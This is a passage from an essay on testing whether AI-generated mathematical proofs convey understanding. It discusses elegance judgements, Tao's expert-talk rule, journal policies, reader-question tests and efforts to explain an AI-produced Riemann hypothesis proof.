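The solutions to Problem 7 show what the referees liked. The problem asked whether every space built according to certain rules can be continuously shrunk to a point, and all four systems found counterexamples. The ETH Zurich and Aarhus system showed that its example is essentially a sphere, which any topologist knows can't be shrunk to a point. Referees said most topologists would choose this approach, and it also gave a stronger result than the other solutions. ChatGPT instead calculated certain algebraic invariants of its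 example. Its proof was also correct, and some referees admired the writing, but the proof was hard to verify because it barely indicated which method of calculation it used.

The ETH Zurich and Aarhus system solved Problem 3 correctly but missed the idea that Aleksa Milojević and Benny Sudakov, who set the problem, considered most important. The problem takes a weighted average of independent random variables, each equal to 1 with probability p and otherwise 0, and asks for which p the average is at least p with probability at least p. Milojević and Sudakov had noticed a connection with the Manickam–Miklós–Singhi conjecture, which concerns how many subsets of a list of numbers must have a nonnegative sum. Known progress on that conjecture proves the inequality for every p up to 10⁻⁴⁶. The system developed a tool that is essentially a case of the conjecture and used it to prove the inequality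 for some values of p, including a family that seems to be new. But it didn't connect this tool to the conjecture, so it missed the result for small p. The referees passed the solution and called it novel.

Referees also found a few AI proofs impressive as mathematics. For Problem 5, about a randomly driven heat equation, the ETH Zurich and Aarhus system produced a new argument that proved a stronger intermediate result than the human solution did. Problem 9 was to find a way to interpret certain coefficients by counting, and referees considered the same system's answer the nicest of the four. They thought it simpler than the human answer but more contrived, which fits the finding that mathematicians don't equate simplicity with beauty.

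The referees agreed on the grade for most solutions. They gave no separate scores for quality, so it is harder to tell how much they agreed about it. On Problem 7, some thought the ETH Zurich and Aarhus solution was closest to how mathematicians write, while others chose ChatGPT's. The referees graded during a two-day meeting at Harvard, where they could ask one another mathematical questions, so their opinions may not have been fully independent.

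A bigger gap is that First Proof did not grade a human solution under the same conditions. Mathematicians also write plenty of dense, unmotivated proofs, and without human solutions for comparison, we can't tell how much worse the AI proofs were. The organisers also limited solutions to 12 pages and asked for ordinary mathematical prose. An expert could read all of them in a sitting or two, which nobody could do with the Riemann code.

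### Whether taste misleads

If mathematicians prefer elegant proofs, they may overlook ugly ones that work. Orzel, a physicist, raises this possibility with another example from Srivastava's lecture, an AI solution to a problem of Erdős. There were two obvious ways to begin. Human mathematicians were drawn to the more elegant one because it led to clever tricks early on. The AI took the other route and solved the problem with difficult but unglamorous techniques.

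Orzel compares this with the history of quantum electrodynamics, the theory of how light and matter interact. When early calculations gave infinite answers, Niels Bohr hoped for a radical revision of the laws of physics. The solution was mostly tedious mathematics showing that the infinities cancel. Orzel suggests that Bohr looked in the wrong place because a revolution would have been more exciting.

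In *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* (Scientific American), Abouzaid describes a similar case from the second round of First Proof, in which one AI system succeeded with a strategy that the problem's authors had thought of but found too tedious to pursue. But the authors had already solved the problem another way, so avoiding the tedious route did not keep them from a solution. Orzel wonders whether a need for elegance had delayed a solution to the problem whose proof repulsed Srivastava, but Srivastava and his students already had an elegant one. The Erdős problem is better evidence because people had tried the attractive route and failed.

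Even then, a few successes can't show that taste is a bad guide, because one would also need to know how many unattractive routes lead nowhere, and mathematicians rarely publish those. A commenter on Orzel's article offered a good explanation of why people might rely on elegance anyway. Exploring an approach by hand takes a long time, so it makes sense to start with ideas that look quick to test, and elegant ideas often do. Computers make exploration much faster, so on this view taste is less useful to an AI system that can try thousands of approaches than it was to people working by hand.

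Márton Balázs, a mathematician at Bristol, thinks that taste will remain valuable. In *The Power of Beauty and Elegance*, Balázs (2026) argues that a feeling for beauty has guided people through a vast number of possible theorems and constructions. He thinks language models are still very far from having that feeling and will struggle to search efficiently without it. An AI system's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which came out a month after his essay, is hard to reconcile with his argument as a claim about finding proofs. He may still be right about choosing what to prove, since Riemann stated the hypothesis, and generations of mathematicians decided that it mattered, long before the proof.

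The case for elegance as a flag doesn't depend on which side of this disagreement is right. A researcher looking for a proof needs to know which approaches will work, and the best one available may well be ugly, while someone reading a finished proof needs to know whether they can learn from it. If people find an argument elegant partly because it is easy for them to explore, then elegance could be a poor guide to finding proofs and still a fairly good sign that a person can follow one.

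## Testing for understanding directly

Mathematicians can also test directly whether people understand a proof, by asking someone to explain it or use it. This takes more work than counting lines, but it measures understanding, which an elegance flag can only estimate.

### Tao's expert-talk rule

Tao suggested the simplest such test in his August 2026 essay on mathematics and AI. In his view, authors should not publish a result unless they can convincingly show that they could give a clear, correct, expert-level talk on it that credits earlier work. He would also call a proof "incomplete" if nobody can explain it properly, even if a proof assistant has accepted it.

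Tao calls a proof "incomplete" even when a kernel has checked every step, because he is thinking of a proof as a contribution to mathematics. He describes five stages in making one. Someone finds the proof, verifies it and explains it clearly, then other mathematicians accept it and build on it, and finally it enters the textbooks. A verified proof that nobody can explain has completed only the first two. Three months before the Riemann proof appeared, Tao warned that a major result might soon be in this position.

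By August, an online database of Erdős's problems had already received dozens of AI-generated proofs of smaller results. In many cases no expert had offered to vouch for the proof, and several submitters said they weren't qualified to check it. No lecture is needed to show that those submissions fail Tao's rule.

The test can be quick when the speaker understands the proof. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (Gamburd, 2026) describes work on singularities in fluid flow that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster did in August with AI assistance. Buckmaster explained the main ideas to Tao in a half-hour phone call. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, released in September, consisted of 166 pages of text and 616,000 lines of Lean. When Gamburd wrote his essay soon afterwards, nobody had publicly said they had read the full text.

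A talk can mislead. A nervous speaker may explain a proof badly despite understanding it, and a fluent one may describe the strategy well but hurry past a step they have taken on trust. An AI system can also write the script. Audience questions are a good defence because a speaker can't rehearse all the answers.

Tao's rule also tests whether a proof's authors can explain it, but a proof is opaque only if no qualified reader can learn from it. The people at OpenAI who ran the model on the unit distance problem may or may not have been able to lecture on its disproof, but Will Sawin and his colleagues could explain it within the month. The rule is a better test for opacity if anyone is allowed to give the talk.

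### The *Annals* policy on computer-assisted proofs

Long before language models, journals had to decide how to handle proofs that nobody could fully check. The editors of the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, say on its *Editorial Board* page that they consider computer-assisted proofs only of "exceptionally important" theorems. The human part of such a proof reduces the problem to one a computer can handle, and referees check it in the traditional way. They may not check the computer part line by line, but they examine how the authors guarded against errors, for example by repeating calculations or by writing "surveyable" code. The editors define this as code that an interested person can readily check is "essentially operating as claimed".

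The journal had learned how hard such refereeing is from Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, which says that no packing of equal spheres is denser than the way grocers stack oranges. According to the maths magazine Plus, the *Annals* invited Hales to submit the proof in 1998. It had 250 pages of ordinary argument and more than 3 gigabytes of code and data. Avigad's *The Mechanization of Mathematics* reports that more than four years passed before the referees began in earnest, and that they warned they didn't have the resources to vouch for the code. Hales responded by starting a project to formalise the whole proof, and he and his collaborators completed it in 2014.

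The *Annals* definition of "surveyable" is narrower than Tymoczko's, which concerned a mathematician's ability to look over an entire proof. Paulson (2023), in *When is a computer proof a proof?*, also discusses surveyability as a quality of proofs in general, along with being convincing and formalisable. Under the *Annals* definition, a reader only needs to see what the code does. A program that proves the result about sums of two squares by trying all 16 pairs of remainders is surveyable, even though it gives no reason for the result. The American Mathematical Society's *Guidelines for the Submission, Refereeing and Publication of Computer-Assisted Proofs* (2017) similarly call for enough detail for experts to validate a proof, and for calculations that independent researchers can examine.

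Alpöge's release would have done very well on the computer part of the *Annals* policy, since several independent kernels accepted it, but it had no human part for the referees to read. In the past, a policy that tested only for correctness still guaranteed some understanding, because a person had to understand a problem quite well to reduce it to a calculation. Now that a proof assistant can check the entire argument, an editor who wants a human part has to require it for the sake of understanding.

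### Questions for readers

A more detailed test is to ask someone specific questions about the proof. Aigner and Ziegler's favourite proof of the Sylvester–Gallai theorem is short enough to illustrate this. The theorem is that if finitely many points in a plane don't all lie on one line, then some line passes through exactly two of them.

| Question | A good answer |
|---|---|
| What is the main idea? | Take the line through at least two of the points, and the point off that line, that are closest together. A third point on the line would give a closer pair. |
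| Where does the proof use the fact that the points aren't all on one line? | It guarantees that there is a point off the line, so there is at least one pair to choose from. |
| Where does it use the fact that there are finitely many points? | A finite set of distances has a smallest member. |
| What fails if there are infinitely many? | There may be no closest pair. |
| Does the proof work for points in three-dimensional space? | Yes. A line and a point off it lie in a single plane, and the rest of the argument stays in that plane. |

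The fourth answer is easy to confirm with the grid of all points whose coordinates are whole numbers. A line through two grid points passes through infinitely many others, so the theorem is false for the grid. The line through (0, 0) and (n, 1) is at distance 1/√(n² + 1) from the point (1, 0). That distance is about 0.1 when n is 10 and 0.01 when n is 100, and it approaches zero as n grows, so there is no closest pair of a line and a point off it.

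A reader could memorise the table, so the examiner should also ask about a case it doesn't cover. Suppose the coordinates are remainders on division by 3, which gives a "plane" of nine points. The line through any two of them contains exactly one more. For example, the line through (0, 0) and (1, 1) also contains (2, 2). The theorem therefore fails, even though the points are finite in number and not all on one line. Someone who understands the proof can explain why it doesn't apply here. The proof needs distances and needs two points to be on the same side of a third, but a point has no sides when coordinates wrap around from 2 to 0.

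Asking for the main idea is the easiest of these tests to fake, because a reader can get it from a summary. Predictions are much harder to fake, and Lean can check them when the proof is formal. The examiner deletes a hypothesis, the reader predicts which step will fail, and Lean shows whether they were right. The result needs some interpretation, because Lean's automated commands often use assumptions that the argument doesn't need, as omega does with the axiom of choice.

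Deleting clauses from the formal statements in the Riemann release, as Artificial Wasteland does, is a good test of whether someone knows what the theorem claims. It doesn't test whether they understand the proof, because they could get everything right without seeing the proof.

Gamburd also describes two tests that mathematicians have proposed for AI. Timothy Gowers asks whether AI can prove theorems by methods that are new and surprising but "with hindsight come to seem beautiful and natural". This is a test of elegance that people can apply only after they have understood the method. Peter Sarnak would give an AI prover no outside data or theory and ask it whether the Ramanujan conjecture, a deep result in number theory, is true. He expects it to fail, because people needed whole theories to prove the conjecture. Sarnak's test measures what a machine can do, so if a machine passed, mathematicians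 would still have to find out whether they could learn anything from its proof.

### How programmers understand code

Programmers often have to understand long formal texts that other people wrote. In *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility*, Letovsky (2026) applies what he learned about this during a PhD in AI in the 1980s to machine-made proofs. He had analysed transcripts of programmers thinking aloud as they maintained existing software. The closest task for a mathematician is adapting a proof to a new case, and researchers could record mathematicians thinking aloud as they do it.

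Letovsky also wrote a system that searched a program for familiar patterns, which he called motifs, and replaced each one with a call to a named routine from a library. He hoped the rewritten program would be shorter and easier to understand because it consisted of known parts.

Mathematicians recognise motifs too. The proof of the Sylvester–Gallai theorem takes the smallest example of something and finds a smaller one, which is a contradiction. Appel and Haken also began this way, with the smallest map that needs five colours. A reader who knows this motif only has to remember what is smallest and how to find something smaller.

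Letovsky therefore suggests measuring how comprehensible a proof is by its size relative to a shared library of definitions and theorems. Repetition within a proof counts against it, since an AI system that never introduces a useful definition may write out the same argument many times. He argues that qualities such as elegance, symmetry and abstraction often make a proof smaller anyway.

Like other measures of length, this one has trouble with EQP's proof of the Robbins conjecture, because that proof fits on a page. Mathlib also has nearly 300,000 theorems, and citing an obscure one shortens a proof without helping a reader who doesn't know it. Letovsky himself says that comprehensibility and insight may need to be treated separately.

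Motifs are more promising as a direct test. An examiner could ask a reader to mark the parts of a proof they recognise, then look at what is left. In EQP's proof, that would be nearly everything. In Alpöge's original code, an expert could set aside a great deal of established mathematics that was missing from Mathlib and concentrate on the 6.6% that makes up the final argument.

### A readable version of every proof

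Yu and Jia (2025), in *Truth Without Comprehension*, propose that every proof should have a version that its readers, whether people or programs, can check with the resources they have. For every proof P and reader a, there should be an approximation Φ(P) that a accepts, that takes no more time and effort to check than a's budget β(a), and that departs in meaning from P by no more than a's tolerance δ(a).

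To put this into practice, Yu and Jia suggest cutting off the proof's tree of dependencies at some depth and replacing everything below with a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the hidden text. Readers could follow the top of the argument and know that nobody had altered the rest.

Yu and Jia consider 1,000 steps of inference an hour a generous reading speed. If each of the roughly 15 million lines of code in Alpöge's original were one step, reading them would take about 15,000 hours, or more than seven years of full-time work. The compact edition, with about 76,000 lines, would take 76 hours, or about two weeks. Both figures are much too low, since many lines of Lean stand for far more than one step, but they show why a shorter version matters even when a computer has checked the longer one.

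They also thought it plausible that AI systems were producing proofs that can hardly be compressed, because each small step could be logically necessary. The Riemann proof, however, could be compressed a great deal, since Sernau cut it to less than a hundredth of its length.

Yu and Jia admit that there is no standard way to measure divergence in meaning, and that some proofs may have no version a person can understand. A more basic weakness is that their condition requires only that the reader accept the version. The version could therefore consist of the theorem, a line citing the main lemma, and a hash in place of the lemma's proof. The hash can show that the hidden proof is unchanged, but it gives no reason to think that the theorem should be true. Alpöge's Main.lean, which proves the Riemann hypothesis by citing other files, is close to such a version. To guarantee understanding, the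 condition would have to require that the reader can do something with the version, such as predict what happens when a hypothesis is removed.

### Reading the Riemann proof

Alpöge was, by his own account, not ready to give Tao's expert-level talk when he released the proof. He wrote in his note that he intended to do his best to understand the argument, "to speak about it, to write it properly". He also expected others to simplify it massively, "likely immediately". Sernau's version appeared five days later.

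The note does offer a main idea. Alpöge calls the argument a descendant of one that Sergei Stepanov used to prove an analogue of the Riemann hypothesis for function fields, which are number systems built from polynomials. Stepanov's method bounds the number of points on a curve by finding a function that vanishes several times at each of them. In the simplest setting, a nonzero polynomial of degree 12 can vanish three times at no more than four points, because 3 × 4 = 12. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of vanishing several times. Alpöge writes that Claude proposed imitating it with a chain of about √X theta lifts for a sum over primes up to X.

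That is a real idea, and a specialist could ask good questions about it. But it is far from an explanation, because it doesn't show why the chain does what the repeated zeros did, or why it should be that long.

The mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki's RH atlas goes further. It divides the argument into 14 components and links their steps to the relevant lines of Lean. It also isolates two deductions that a kernel has checked separately, so readers can study them without the rest of the proof. One of them derives the Riemann hypothesis from an upper bound on certain sums over primes.

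The atlas gives enough detail to follow that deduction. For any small ε, the sums stay below x^(½ + 9ε) for every x from Y to Y^(3/2), and Y can be as large as one likes. If Y is 10,000, the range runs up to a million. Suppose the zeta function had a zero with real part 0.6, and take a number between ½ and 0.6, such as 0.55. Setting ε = 0.005 makes the bound x^0.545, so the sums stay below x^0.55 on these ranges. The analysis shows that this can't happen if such a zero exists, so there is no such zero. The same argument works for any real part above ½, because ε can be as small as necessary.

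A reader who has followed this can answer some of the examiner's questions. With only the weaker bound x^0.7, the argument would rule out zeros with real part above 0.7 but no others. The reader can also begin to say where the proof fails for Davenport and Heilbronn's function, which has zeros off the line. Its zeros also come in mirrored pairs, so the last step, which uses that symmetry, still works. The proof must fail earlier, where it uses primes.

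A reader can't learn from the atlas why the bound holds, which is the hardest question. The atlas names the tools and links to the code, and only some of the terms in that part of the argument had individual checks. Automatic maps are even less informative. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* colours each file by field of mathematics, but its labels match a language model's reading of the file only about half the time.

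Rubinstein is working to close this gap. The first version of his AI-assisted guide had 164 pages, and the second, released a day later, had 265. The additions include the reduction of the main inequality to 13 hypotheses, a list of the published results that the Lean code uses, and a full account of the simplest case, which involves a figure-eight curve called the lemniscate. When Rubinstein updated his page on 26 November, the second version was still the latest, and he described it as a work in progress.

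The guide is useful because it divides the unexplained part of the proof into pieces. A specialist can take one hypothesis, try to prove it in ordinary language, and test their understanding on the lemniscate. The formal proof removes any doubt about the theorem, but the hypotheses are the guide's own restatements, and one of them could be wrong or badly chosen. Given Tao's warning about over-polished exposition, 265 fluent pages written with AI also may not teach a reader much.

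Nobody knows how long the rest will take. Torres reports that Scott Aaronson expects the work of distilling the ideas to take years.

### Whether understanding has to come first

De Toffoli and Duede would not call the Riemann code a proof until people can share and understand it. They argue that a proof gives us a reason to believe a theorem without taking anyone's word for it, since in principle we can go through it ourselves. With an opaque formal proof, we have to trust the software and the people who ran it.

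Mathematicians often rely on one another's word, as De Toffoli and Duede accept. Paulson points out that doing mathematics today already requires trusting tens of thousands of pages of other people's work, and asks why we shouldn't trust some software as well. Hales's referees couldn't vouch for all of his proof, but the kernel later verified it in full. Paulson seems to be right about whether we know that the theorem is true. But De Toffoli and Duede most want a proof to give mathematicians ideas they can pass on and use, and a kernel doesn't provide those.

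*A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026) contains a declaration that Tao and 24 other Fields medallists signed on 11 September, three days after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result. Within a week it had more than 7,000 signatures. The medallists call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. A solution used to be a sure sign of new insight, which mathematicians then developed through talks, discussions and simplifications until a student could learn it from a textbook. The medallists write that AI companies often rush to announce results, leaving no time for a proper write-up or for isolating the new ideas, but they accept that AI could enhance understanding.

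Others think the result can come first. András Juhász, a mathematician at Oxford, argues in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026) that the purpose of mathematics is to advance public knowledge and understanding, not to give researchers a rewarding journey. He imagines cancer researchers turning down a cure that AI could find in weeks because they value running experiments. Once an AI system produces a checkable, human-readable proof, he says, people can study its techniques and generalise them.

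That is what happened with the unit distance disproof. It applies less well to the Riemann code, which was checkable but not human-readable. Juhász was also arguing against people who want to keep AI away from certain problems. Tao's rule would not do that, since it only limits what authors can publish before they understand it. If anything, the Riemann case is a reason not to extend the rule to releasing code, since Naskręcki and Rubinstein could start work within a day because Alpöge posted the proof before he could explain it.

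Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replied to the medallists in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). He agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but says that what counts as understanding changes. His best example is the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof runs to thousands of pages, more than one person can fully absorb. Making sense of an AI proof may likewise take "a village of mathematicians". If so, an examiner should put the questions to a group. The proof would pass if the group's members could between them explain every part, and at least one could explain how the parts fit together.

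Knowledge often comes before understanding. Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, recalls trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem when he was about 11. He took the differences between successive cubes, then the differences between those, and so on. The cubes 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125 give 7, 19, 37 and 61, then 12, 18 and 24, then 6 and 6. He found by experiment that nth powers always end in a constant row of n!, which for cubes is 3 × 2 × 1 = 6. This happens because each round of differences lowers the highest power by one and multiplies the leading coefficient by the old power. Someone who knows the pattern has a good reason to look for that explanation.

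But someone has to study the proof. The blogger Persiflage (2026), in *Initial Thoughts on RH*, greeted the Riemann proof with "Amazing!" and looks forward to learning more as mathematicians come to understand it together. A problem this famous will attract many people who want to explain its proof. Tao expects verified AI proofs in general to accumulate faster than people can write them up, and a minor theorem may wait a very long time for someone like Rubinstein to explain its proof.

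### Elegance as a first screen

If there are far more proofs than experts to examine them, the cost of a test matters as much as its accuracy.

| Test | Cost and speed | Reliability | How to game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A program measures length, assumptions or generality | Minutes to hours of computing | Misses short opaque proofs and marks some clear ones | Optimise the proof for the measure |
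| Experts compare proofs for elegance | Several experts read at least two proofs | Groups agree well about simple proofs; unknown for very hard ones | Polish the writing |
| Someone gives an expert-level talk | About an hour to hear, perhaps years to prepare | Good if the audience asks searching questions | Rehearse a script |
| A reader answers questions and adapts the proof | An expert writes new questions for each proof | Probably the best evidence of understanding | Find out the questions in advance |

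The automatic check is the weakest test but requires by far the fewest resources, so it makes sense to use it first. Tao similarly suggests that journal editors could use AI tools to screen submissions for inadequate verification, missing attribution or incoherent exposition, much as they now use software to detect plagiarism. He insists that passing such a filter is no substitute for acceptance by human mathematicians.

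In the earlier invented example, 20 of 100 machine-made proofs explain. Experts who questioned readers about all 100 would find all 20. If they first used the elegance test as a screen and questioned readers only about the 35 proofs it left unmarked, they would find 15, with about a third of the work. An editor could return the marked proofs to their authors with the reason, such as an unused hypothesis or a long list of cases, so that those who wrote the 5 missed proofs could revise and resubmit them.

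The saving would shrink once authors knew about the screen, because they could have an AI system rewrite each proof until it passed. Editors could check for this by sending experts a few marked and unmarked proofs chosen at random. If a growing share of the unmarked proofs turned out to be opaque, that would mean authors were tailoring proofs to the screen, and editors would need a new one.

A screen is most useful for proofs that no expert is waiting to read, like those in the Erdős database. A proof of a famous conjecture shouldn't be screened, because experts want to understand the argument whether or not it would pass.
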